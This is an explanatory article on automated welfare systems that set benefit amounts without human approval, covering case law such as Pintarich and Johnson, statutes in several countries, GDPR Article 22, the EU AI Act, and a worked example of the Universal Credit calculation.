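# Automated welfare systems: how computers set benefit amounts without human approval

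## How a benefit amount is decided, by people and by computer

An automated welfare system is a computer system that decides whether a person qualifies for a benefit, or how much they receive, and carries out the decision without an official approving the individual case. For example, when a parent applies for parental benefit, a program looks up her earnings, applies the rules and sends the money. Officials helped write the rules into the program, and one of them may have checked some of the facts, but nobody looked at her case between the calculation and the payment. For most of the twentieth century, officials made these entitlement decisions.

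Such systems are common, and most are technically simple. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), thirteen Swedish government agencies made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019, including decisions on benefits, tax and driving permits. Computers made 121 million of those with no official involved. The programs followed fixed rules, and none of the agencies used artificial intelligence for these decisions.

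### The stages of a claim

Approval is one step in a longer process, and the Dutch student grant illustrates the whole process well. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how the officials who ran the grant went from judging every student to hardly seeing any.

A claim starts with an application. In the 1950s, Dutch students dealt with an official at the State Student Grants Department, who often knew them from the year before. By the late 1990s, students were sending their details straight to the agency's computer by floppy disk, modem or the early web. The designers of an online form also decide what the agency will accept as an application. British law lets some groups claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, up to a month in advance, but the online system doesn't accept early claims, according to the Child Poverty Action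 Group (CPAG), a UK charity, in Computer Weekly's *Charity demands transparency in digital universal credit system*.

Next the agency has to establish the facts. To decide whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, Dutch officials phoned students to ask how they were doing, contacted deans about academic progress, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. A rules-based program does none of this, but it can fetch records. The redesigned Dutch system drew incomes from the tax authorities and personal details from the municipalities. In the United States, the Social Security Administration can now obtain medical records for disability claims "within seconds or minutes", according to an official quoted in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026).

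Even a correctly calculated benefit can be wrong if the record behind it is out of date, however quickly that record arrived. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency makes about nine million decisions a year on the income figure that determines sickness and parental benefit. The figure normally matches what people earn, but many applicants confirm the old figure even when it is wrong, and the agency carries out only limited checks. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) estimates that this leads to underpayment in around 40,000 cases a year.

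A person or computer then tests eligibility by checking the facts against each condition in the law. British lawyers call the finding on a single condition a determination. Determinations make up a decision, as CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) explains, and a claimant cannot challenge a determination until it has become part of a formal decision. Many conditions are simple comparisons, such as whether the claimant is over 18 or has more than £16,000 in savings. Sweden has automated a slightly harder check, whether parents from outside the EU have a legal right to stay in the country, and the Swedish National Audit Office's *Social insurance coverage in international mobility* recommends doing the same for other benefits. Other conditions are harder to automate. A Universal Credit claimant must accept a list of commitments unless "exceptional circumstances" make that unreasonable, and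 such circumstances are hard to list in advance.

The next step is to set the amount. Dutch officials had wide freedom here too, and they sometimes gave a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. A program calculates the amount from the facts and the rules, with no room for judgment. It starts with a standard sum, adds any amounts the rules allow for children, rent or disability, and applies the means test, a rule that reduces or removes a benefit according to income or savings. For example, if the maximum is 800 a month and the benefit falls by 50 for every 100 earned, a person who earns 600 loses 300 and receives 500.

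Line chiefs in the Dutch department that handled student grants used to approve their officers' decisions before payment, which gave them some control over the work. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision and the officer only accepted or rejected it. In practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, officers "merely pressed a button". A new Student Finance Act removed the officer's approval in 1986. From then on, clerks keyed in the forms, the computer produced and printed a decision, and the agency sent it to the student. This made the Dutch grant an automated welfare system, though the agency still employed many people.

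An award rarely stays correct for long, since people move, find work or fall ill. An officer would reopen the file when a letter arrived, but a program can recalculate whenever it receives a new record, as the Universal Credit system does each month with employers' payroll data. British law requires a new decision to change an award, either a revision, which corrects the old decision from its start, or a supersession, which replaces it from a later date. Agencies still rely heavily on claimants to report changes. Swedish recipients must report changes in income, housing costs or capacity to work unless the agencies already have the information. The agencies handle these changes so poorly that recipients risk wrong payments and large repayment demands, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Ineffective processing of changed circumstances in the social insurance system* (2026).

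The last stage is review. After 1986 in the Netherlands, a human assessor saw a student's application only if the student lodged a formal objection. The agency kept a few of its old-style officials in an objections and appeals department to handle these cases. This kind of review happens after the decision has taken effect.

### Where a person may stand

A person can therefore enter the process at three points: judging the facts that go in, approving the result before it takes effect, and reviewing it if someone complains. An agency can keep people at the first and last points but have nobody approve the result. For example, a nurse might record what an elderly man can and cannot do, a formula might turn her answers into a funding level (Australia's aged care assessment tool follows this pattern), and a reviewer might hear his complaint months later. Nobody in that chain checks whether the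 amount makes sense for him before it takes effect.

When a government says that people remain involved, it is useful to ask at which steps. Universal Credit is a mixed case. According to CPAG, officials still carry out many steps by hand, while programs gather employees' earnings and calculate awards. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, has maintained that it does not make automated decisions and only automates "rules-based processing steps", as JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) records. Under the definition used here, what the DWP calls the process matters less than whether an official looks at the individual case before the amount takes effect.

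*A Judge Over Your Mechanical Shoulder* (Hall, 2022), a thesis on British administrative law, separates a human "in the loop", who decides with a program's help, from a human "on the loop", who can step in but otherwise lets the program's output stand. Human approval here means that, before a decision takes effect, an official looks at the individual case and has the power to change the result. A human on the loop may never open the file, so this arrangement doesn't count as human approval. The Dutch officers of the early 1980s are hard to classify because they had the power to change results but, by the account above, had more or less stopped looking at the cases.

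### Calculating an amount and scoring a person

A rules-based system, such as the means test above, is a program whose steps and weights people wrote in advance. Anyone with the rules and the facts can, in principle, redo the sum by hand. In machine learning, developers fit a program to past cases so that it finds patterns for scoring new ones. A learned score would measure something like how closely a claimant resembles earlier people who stayed unemployed or were overpaid, using weights that no legislator chose.

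Governments sometimes use a predictive score to determine support. Alston's (2019) report to the UN General Assembly, *Extreme poverty and human rights*, cites two examples. An Austrian algorithm sorted jobseekers into categories that determined the help they would get from job centres, and a Polish court struck down a scheme for the unemployed as unconstitutional. Prediction is far more common in fraud control, and people often confuse the two uses.

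Sweden's Social Insurance Agency pays parental benefit by rule. It has also scored applicants for a related benefit, paid to parents who stay home with a sick child, to choose whom to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* examined the scoring model. The official in charge told Lighthouse Reports (2024) that being investigated is no disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But the agency delays payment in the meantime, so a flag can hurt someone without changing the amount due. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) describes how Michigan's MiDAS system, built to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, did much more harm by falsely accusing tens of thousands of people. Because both systems were used to detect fraud, their failures are poor evidence about whether a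 program can be trusted to calculate a pension. Australia's Robodebt scheme is closer to benefit calculation, because it calculated how much money people supposedly owed.

### From the 1960s to "digital by design"

Welfare offices first used computers to store records and print decisions. The Dutch grants department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s to store students' details and print the officers' decisions. Swedish agencies have made automated decisions since the 1970s, and Hall notes that an American system was comparing claimants' declared income with electronic wage files in the same decade. In many places, officers still handled the claims while computers did the calculations.

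In the Dutch case, growth in the number of applicants helped push officers out, and so did a series of standardising steps that each left them less to do. Once the agency had a template for its decision letters, it needed fixed categories of case to fill it. Those categories required a standard assessment, which needed only certain facts, so the agency could standardise the questions too.

Automated decisions reached mass income support in Britain in the 2010s, though they were already in use for Dutch students in 1986. According to a 2005 government strategy, British staff still had to turn some online applications into paper before they could process them. Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024) recount in *Universal Credit* that the DWP proposed in 2010 to fold six benefits into Universal Credit and said that claims, assessments and awards would "usually be made automatically". Mears, in an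 article also called *You reap what you code*, describes the result as the UK's first "digital-by-design" benefit, which most people claim and manage online. By 2023 it had 5.9 million recipients.

### Which benefits suit calculation

A good rule of thumb from Bovens and Zouridis is that law is easy to put into code when it has an if/then structure, and hard when it names a goal and asks an official to weigh interests. Flat-rate child benefit is close to the ideal case for a computer. The amount depends on the number of children, perhaps on their ages, and on where the family lives, and official registers often already hold all of this information.

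Means-tested income support is still arithmetic, but the inputs keep changing. Earnings vary from month to month, and couples form and separate. Somebody also has to decide what counts as income and which period it belongs to. Even when the rules are definite, the amount can be wrong for a particular household.

Disability benefits and care funding are harder still to calculate because they depend on need, which no register records. Someone must first describe the claimant's life as a set of answers or scores before a formula can be applied. Agencies are introducing newer technology into this work with some caution. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which decides disability claims from former soldiers, said in July 2026 that AI would not replace human claims processors. A Democratic member of Congress said some staff had complained that the claims technology was producing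 incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

### The reasons on each side

Supporters of removing human approval argue first that it speeds up decisions. Early in the pandemic the DWP processed nearly a million Universal Credit claims in a fortnight, which CPAG, in *Universal credit and access to justice*, attributes partly to automatic calculation. Supporters also point to cost: the Swedish National Audit Office found that automation had made parental benefit cheaper to run. Records from employers and tax offices can save claimants from having to report their earnings, and a program avoids some of the mistakes that people make. Another argument is that a program treats claimants more equally because it doesn't act on chance observations about them. The head of the Dutch grants department once saw a student arrive by car and decided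 that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

People who want to keep human approval worry about errors that affect thousands of people at once. Alston cites Ontario, where the auditor-general reported 1,132 cases of error in eligibility and payment amounts, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars, under a new system that caseworkers reportedly had to work around to get people fair treatment. An official with discretion, the lawful freedom to choose between outcomes based on a person's circumstances, could bend a rule for one claimant, but Dedyaev argues that softening a coded rule means redesigning the system. Some of that freedom passes to the software's designers, whom claimants never meet. Claimants may also find the result hard to understand or challenge. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 44 Universal Credit recipients and found that automated payment left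 some of them with less time, money and peace of mind. The Swedish auditors approved of automation on the whole, but they too found a problem, which was that agencies did little to check whether their fully automated decisions were correct.

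## When a computer's result counts as a decision, and who may authorise it

A benefits program produces many results before a payment is made, such as an income figure for the month or a score that marks a file for investigation. Only some of these are decisions in law. The difference matters for appeals, and because an agency usually can't simply change a decision once it has made one. The main tests in statutes and court rulings are whether a result has legal effect and whether it is final. They differ on whether a person must also have thought about the case.

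### Legal effect and finality

German benefits law defines a decision unusually clearly. Section 31 of *SGB X*, the code on benefits procedure published by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (the federal employment agency), covers any measure an authority takes to settle an individual case under public law that aims at direct legal effect outside the authority. A notice granting a woman 500 euros a month fits this definition, but a fraud score that staff use only to choose which files to open does not, because it leaves her rights unchanged.

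Under the same code, a decision takes effect, as worded in the notice, when the agency notifies the person. The agency may correct obvious typing or arithmetic errors at any time. Taking back a wrongly generous award is harder, because the agency must weigh the public interest against the claimant's trust in the award, and that trust normally prevails if the claimant has spent the money in good faith. If the agency wrongly refused a benefit, it must reverse the refusal even after the appeal deadline and pay up to four years of arrears. A notice from a computer binds the agency as much as one from an officer, because none of these rules depends on what an official was thinking.

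### The letter in *Pintarich*

In a tax case, Australian judges had to decide whether a decision also requires a mental process. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Joseph Pintarich had filed his returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, discussed the request by phone and then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. He never read the resulting letter. In it, the Tax Office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. This was about A$318,000 less than Pintarich's account balance. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The Tax Office later told him it had issued the letter in error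 and refused to waive most of the interest.

According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), Pintarich argued that the Tax Office had used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, so it could not use the power again. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, waived the interest. Two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, still ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest needs "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he wrongly believed he needed a senior colleague's approval to waive more than A$75,000.

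The majority took their test from a refugee case in which a tribunal member had plainly made up his mind, and the dispute was over whether he had made the result final. They saw no reason not to apply the same test to a waiver of interest. They accepted that the outcome might look unfair, but they thought such mix-ups were unlikely to be common.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the majority had turned a description of how officials usually decide into a requirement, just as automated systems were making that description out of date. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static," he wrote. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether people outside the agency would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority to waive the interest and was doing his ordinary job when he caused the letter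 to go out. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter and then signs the typist's mistaken version without checking it. He also pointed out that a court order is still a decision even when it fails to express what the judge intended. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, so the majority's ruling stands (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty*).

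The ruling is narrow. It concerns a single tax power, which an official may use only when "satisfied" of certain things, and the majority accepted that their test might not suit every issue. Kerr's approach works better for mass benefits, though. If a decision always requires human thought, a fully automated award is not a decision unless a statute makes it one. An agency could then disown a generous letter, as the Tax Office did, and a claimant could argue that an automated cancellation had no legal force, so neither side could be sure whether an automated result was binding.

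### Statutes that let a computer decide

Several legislatures have dealt with this by giving the computer's result legal force in advance. In Britain, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* covers any decision, determination or assessment that the minister's officers may make under a long list of benefit laws. "A computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" may make it instead. Parliament has kept adding to the list, which now includes Universal Credit, the state pension and Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for people of working age. If the law allows a contractor to make a decision, the contractor's computer may make it too. The section has no exception for hard questions, so on its face it covers a judgment about "exceptional circumstances" as well as the adding up of a rent allowance.

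The Australian equivalent is section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999*, which HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021) quotes. The Secretary, the department's top official, may use computer programs under the Secretary's control for any purpose for which the Secretary may make social security decisions. The law then treats the program's decision as the Secretary's own, even if nobody thought about the case, so the *Pintarich* problem should not arise in social security.

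German agencies have had a similar power since 2017. Section 31a of the benefits procedure code lets them issue a decision by computer, with no human involvement, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would not pick up. For example, if a man writes on his form that his employer has gone bankrupt and stopped paying him, the agency must take that into account even if the program has no field for it.

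Germany's general rule for other authorities is stricter. According to Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, they may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Section 31a does not include these conditions, although an official presumably has reason to handle a case that calls for judgment. The practical weakness of the benefits rule is that a person or part of the program has to identify a case as unusual before any official has seen it.

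New Zealand law used to allow automated decisions only for particular tasks. In May 2026, Parliament rushed through a bill that lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system "to make any decision, exercise any power" under specified provisions, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The ministry said the changes would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT. The ministry's disclosure statement on the bill, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), describes one of the first uses, the yearly review of certain benefits. If a client confirms that the details on file are correct, the program continues the benefit at the current rate. If the client doesn't reply in time, the program suspends it, and after eight weeks without a reply the ministry cancels most benefits. Staff must check some cases first, such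 as those of clients who have declared no change for three years. The New Zealand Gazette's *Use of an automated electronic system* (2026) records approval for two benefits paid to people who look after other people's children, with effect from 1 July 2026.

Every disclosure statement must indicate whether the bill creates or amends a power to make decisions with a significant impact on people's rights. The ministry answered no, although it said elsewhere in the statement that automated suspensions might cause people to lose income. It apparently thought the bill only changed the decision-maker for powers that already existed.

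Critics worry mainly about how broad the power is. Officials have promised to automate only simple cases, and *Modernising our processes* (2026), from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, refers to "rules-based" decisions. But CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* objects that "straightforward" has no fixed meaning and that the ministry itself decides which cases qualify. The main safeguard is an Automated Decision-Making Standard, set out in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). According to the ministry, staff must be substantially involved wherever it can't remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias in an automated process. CCS Disability Action replies that the ministry can rewrite the Standard without going to Parliament. That is a fair point, though the bill also set out what the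 Standard must consider and widened the list of bodies the ministry must consult about it. The Privacy Commissioner's office welcomed those safeguards but remained concerned about the general power.

### How much human involvement data protection law requires

Data protection law gives individuals a right against the automation that authorising statutes permit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Granting, cutting or refusing a benefit clearly has legal effects. Article 22 applies whatever the type of program, whether it is a means test written decades ago or a machine-learned score.

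Article 22 still allows automated welfare decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that law contains suitable measures to protect people's rights and interests. Section 31a of the German code can serve as such a law, although lawyers can still argue about whether its safeguards are enough. An agency can use health data in solely automated decisions only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and it needs safeguards in both cases. This stricter rule affects disability benefits much more than child benefit.

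The word "solely" leaves a way round the rule, because an agency could employ a clerk to accept every result and then say that a human had decided. The EU Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the lender would be unable to explain the score to her, and SCHUFA would have no duty to.

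The SCHUFA ruling doesn't fit benefit agencies exactly, because they usually calculate the figure and make the decision themselves. Under its reasoning, though, the computer's proposal was probably already the decision when Dutch student grant officers merely pressed a button. The court didn't say how strongly a person must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision, so an officer who changes one result in fifty would be a hard case.

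Britain set its own test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. These provisions came into force on 5 February 2026. They also reversed the default, so organisations may now generally make significant decisions by computer if they provide safeguards, including the chance to contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for health and other sensitive data.

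The new test makes it harder for the Department for Work and Pensions to deny that it makes automated decisions in Universal Credit. The department has maintained that it automates only processing steps, but the Act applies to the decision. When the system recalculates an award each month from payroll data, it is hard to identify anyone who is meaningfully involved in setting the new amount. The result would still be lawful if the department provided the safeguards.

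### Limits on what a legislature may hand over

French constitutional law restricts which programs may decide alone. In June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC, the Constitutional Council upheld a law that let public bodies base individual decisions entirely on an algorithm. It relied on several conditions, including a right to challenge the decision and a ban on using sensitive data. The public body must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. The Council therefore held that a public body cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and validation.

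A fixed means test easily meets this standard. It is less clear whether a machine-learned model does if developers train it once and then freeze it. The ban on self-revising algorithms might not apply, because the model doesn't revise its rules while in use. But the agency would still have to explain in detail how the model reached a particular claimant's result, which is difficult with learned weights.

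In the United States, federal law requires states to use merit-system employees, who are public servants hired under civil service rules, to certify households for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (formerly food stamps). Federal regulations reserve the interview and the eligibility decision for these employees. The rule has mostly affected states that tried to hand the work to private contractors. It allows a computer to calculate the benefit amount, and it can't ensure that the employee checks the computer's proposal carefully. But to remove the employee altogether, a state would need a change in the federal rules or permission to depart from them.

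An agency can also limit the kinds of result it lets a computer decide. Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making* describes a computer that makes winter heating awards when people meet the criteria, while caseworkers handle manual applications.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act probably doesn't cover most of the systems that calculate benefits. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that automatically apply rules only people have defined. A program that subtracts 50 from the benefit for every 100 earned fits that exclusion. The programs behind Sweden's millions of automated decisions also seem to fit it. The boundary is less clear for elaborate expert systems, because the preamble also mentions logic-based systems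 that infer from encoded knowledge. If an agency used a learned model to read medical letters and a fixed formula to set the amount, the Act could cover the model even if it wouldn't cover the formula alone.

A system that meets the Act's definition of AI is high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Developers must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and achieve suitable accuracy. They must also design the system so that its overseers can disregard or reverse its output. Public bodies must appoint competent people to oversee the system. They must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. This oversight does not have to include human approval, since a human "on the loop" may be enough.

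None of these high-risk duties applies to benefit systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The definition makes sense for a law about AI, but it can exclude harmful welfare systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm with simple arithmetic, so a European copy would probably fall outside the AI Act. The GDPR and ordinary administrative law would still apply.

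### Australia's unfinished general law

Robodebt is the main reason Australia has been promising a general law on automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* records that the Royal Commission into the scheme asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The department then consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission's report, the government was still developing a framework and gave the Attorney-General the task of leading that work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

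Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has tried to move faster. On 7 September 2026 she introduced a bill that would make agencies disclose their automated decisions, require human oversight and a power of override for high-risk ones, and give people a fast right to review. Her announcement, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), reports that more than 80 per cent of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions. The respondents were constituents who chose to take part, so the figure is weak evidence about Australians in general. OPAX's bill-tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists the second reading on the day of introduction as the latest stage. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support.

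From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making*. iTnews reported that when the information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so, and those four did not explain clearly how.

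By contrast, a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum defines these to include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. The drafters may have wanted this wording because it would supply by statute the mental step that the majority in *Pintarich* found missing. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, called automation of this kind particularly concerning where people's most basic rights are at stake, and warned that an automated NDIS decision would be harder to review.

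The government's drafters are wary of such provisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which is guidance and not official policy, distinguishes decisions based on objective criteria from those that need judgment, such as whether a person has made "reasonable efforts". Agencies that want to automate the second kind should first take advice from the Attorney-General's Department. They can also expect Senate committees to ask whether the system would apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual treatment.

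### Whether an official is still responsible

Each step in a natural defence of the authorising statutes needs checking. The defence is that the legislature allowed a computer to make the decision and the law treats the result as an official's, so an official is still responsible and the claimant has lost nothing.

The first premise is that the legislature authorised the decision. Legislatures have often authorised the use of a computer, but that power covers only decisions that the Secretary could lawfully have made without one. Section 6A was already in force when Robodebt was running, and the Royal Commission still found the scheme unlawful. British law forbids officials to "fetter" a discretion, which means following a fixed rule when they are supposed to consider each case. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, argues that automation without human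 oversight may fetter discretion even though section 2 permits computers to decide.

The defence also assumes that the program applies the law as passed and later amended. A program can fail to do this without anyone intending it. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, examined the Australian system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The employment department had itself developed a change in the law but failed to incorporate it into its policies and processes. The report also mentions 45 jobseekers who lost their payments through automated cancellations, under a power that the department paused in September 2024. An officer can misread a new law too, but other officers may read it correctly, whereas an outdated program makes the same mistake in every case the change affects.

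The statutes do achieve something by making an official responsible. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells Australian drafters to name a person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for the computer's decisions. This will usually be the minister or the head of the agency, though in some cases the guidance allows the agency itself. The claimant then knows whose decision she is challenging, and the agency can't easily disown it as the Tax Office did in *Pintarich*. But a department head who legally makes millions of decisions a year has not weighed any particular one. She can fairly answer only for the system, including how her staff tested it and whether they look for errors. Holding her responsible for that is useful, and probably fairer than blaming a clerk who presses a button. But it only works if somebody checks the system, and the Swedish auditors found that agencies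 did little checking.

The last step, that the claimant has lost nothing, is the weakest. A responsible official helps her only if some official can change the result, and the law can make an official responsible for a result that the official can't change. In Australian aged care, for instance, the legal decision-maker had to accept the algorithm's classification. The issue does come up in the drafting guidance, where agencies are asked to work out how an official's power to substitute a different decision would fit with rights of review. But even when officials have a good power of substitution, they usually use it after the computer's decision has taken effect. An officer who approved cases beforehand might have caught the mistake before the claimant missed a rent payment, or might have approved the case with little scrutiny. Which is more likely depends on how officers behave, and can't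 be determined from an authorising statute.

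## Turning benefit law into a calculation

A statute can authorise a computer to decide a claim, but somebody has to turn the benefit rules into instructions the computer can run. Universal Credit is a useful example because its formula is short and judges have examined one of its odder results in detail. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) (*Johnson*), the Court of Appeal considered the case of people whose employers sometimes paid them twice within one benefit month. The program that calculates Universal Credit is an ordinary rules-based system. The DWP told Parliament, in an answer available on Parallel Parliament, that it does not use machine learning to calculate entitlement to any benefit.

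### The formula

The Welfare Reform Act 2012 gives the outline of the calculation, and ministers fill in the detail by regulation. For each monthly assessment period, the sum is:

Award = maximum amount − 55% of (earnings − work allowance) − other income

The maximum amount is a standard allowance plus any amounts for children, housing, disability or caring. The work allowance is what a claimant can earn before the benefit starts to fall. Only people responsible for a child or with limited capability for work get one, so for everyone else the reduction starts with the first pound they earn. The rate at which earnings reduce the benefit, known as the taper, is 55 per cent. It was 63 per cent at the time of *Johnson*. Other income, such as a pension, reduces the award pound for pound.

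Suppose a single mother aged 30 has a five-year-old child, pays £600 in rent that the benefit covers in full, and takes home £1,000 a month. The government's *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* gives a standard allowance of £424.90 for a single person of 25 or over and £303.94 for her child, so with her rent, her maximum amount is £1,328.84. Her work allowance is £427 because she gets help with rent; it would be £710 if she didn't. The program subtracts 55 per cent of the remaining £573 of her pay, or £315.15, from her maximum and awards her £1,013.69. If she also had £7,000 in savings, the program would count £4.35 of income for every £250 above £6,000, whatever the savings earned, and she would lose another £17.40.

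The arithmetic is easy, and most of the regulations define what goes into it, such as which expenses to deduct from earnings and which compensation payments to ignore. They also define the monthly assessment period, which starts on the day of the month when entitlement began. A woman who becomes entitled on 12 March has periods that run from the 12th of one month to the 11th of the next, and she can't choose different dates later. The department pays her within seven days of the end of each period.

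### From payroll to payment

For most employees, the earnings figure comes from their employer. When the employer runs its payroll, it reports each person's pay to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax office, through a system called Real Time Information. HMRC passes the report to the DWP, whose program adds up the pay reported for the claimant's current period and applies the formula. The claimant then sees a statement in her online account and is paid about a week later (Griffiths, 2021, *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making*).

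At the time of *Johnson*, regulation 61 required the department to calculate a claimant's earnings from the information it received from HMRC during the assessment period, regardless of when the claimant did the work. If it received nothing, it had to treat the earnings as nil.

In an ordinary month, no case manager needs to check a claimant's pay. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) says the system adjusts the award "without the need for a separate decision about the amount of earnings". An official has to decide the earnings figure only in exceptional cases, such as when the claimant disputes it or the department thinks an employer's report is wrong or missing. Claimants still supply some other facts themselves. Self-employed people report their earnings every month, and parents upload evidence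 of what they spent on childcare.

The payroll feed is convenient but has faults. Griffiths notes that HMRC had acknowledged data problems in about 10 per cent of payroll schemes, and that disputes over earnings rose fourfold between 2017 and 2018. These figures are several years old, and a count of disputes leaves out claimants who never noticed a mistake. In *Johnson*, though, the department had the correct pay figures, and the trouble came from the dates.

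### Two paydays in one period

Suppose a claimant has a maximum amount of 1,000, a work allowance of 400 and a salary of 1,000 a month. In a normal period the program deducts 330, which is 55 per cent of the 600 she earns above the allowance, and pays her 670.

Suppose that her payday and the start of her assessment period both fall on the last day of the month. 30 June 2018 was a Saturday, so an employer would typically pay on Friday the 29th, the final day of the period that began on 31 May. She received her May salary on 31 May, so the program counts two salaries in that period and none in the next.

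| | Benefit for first period | Benefit for second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One salary in each period | 670 | 670 | 1,340 |
| Both salaries in the first period | 120 | 1,000 | 1,120 |

She has earned the same amount but receives 220 less in benefit, which is 55 per cent of one work allowance. When both salaries fall in one period, she can deduct only one allowance from them, and in the next period she has no earnings from which to deduct the other. The loss is the same whatever her salary, as long as the salary exceeds the allowance and the double salary doesn't reduce her award to zero.

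A claimant can gain if two salaries in one period reduce her award to zero. With a salary of 1,500, she would normally receive 395 per period, or 790 over two. If both salaries fall in one period, the formula gives a negative number and the program pays nothing. She then gets the full 1,000 for the next period, when she has no salary, which leaves her 210 better off. So a rule that moves the second salary back to its usual period helps most of the people affected but costs some of them money.

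### The *Johnson* case

Danielle Johnson was a school dinner lady who earned £472 a month. She claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, the day before she started work, because Jobcentre staff told her to complete the application there and then. Nobody warned her that the date mattered. Her awards later varied between about £480 and more than £900, depending on how many paydays fell in each assessment period.

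The Court of Appeal found that in 2018 someone with Johnson's pay and assessment dates would have no salary in four of the twelve assessment periods. The work allowance was then £192 and the taper 63 per cent, so losing the allowance four times would cost about £484, which is close to Johnson's estimate that she was losing £500 a year.

Three other single mothers brought the case with her. One of them, Claire Woods, hesitated over a promotion because receiving the higher salary twice in one assessment period would have left her with no benefit for that period. She later took less skilled work with employers whose paydays avoided this problem. Her sister, whose assessment period started on the 15th, never had it. Woods also closed her claim, hoping to start again with new dates, but claimants who returned within six months kept their old ones.

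The judges first had to decide whether the program was applying the law correctly. Under regulation 54, earnings for a period were "to be based on the actual amounts received in that period". In January 2019 the Divisional Court, part of the High Court, read "based on" as allowing adjustments when a salary plainly belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal disagreed in June 2020. Lady Justice Rose held, with some reluctance, that the department had to count what people actually received. One of her reasons was that the drafters meant a computer to do the calculation, "rather than a DWP officer able to make an evaluative determination". The program had therefore followed the regulation, but the court still had to decide whether a reasonable minister could leave it unchanged.

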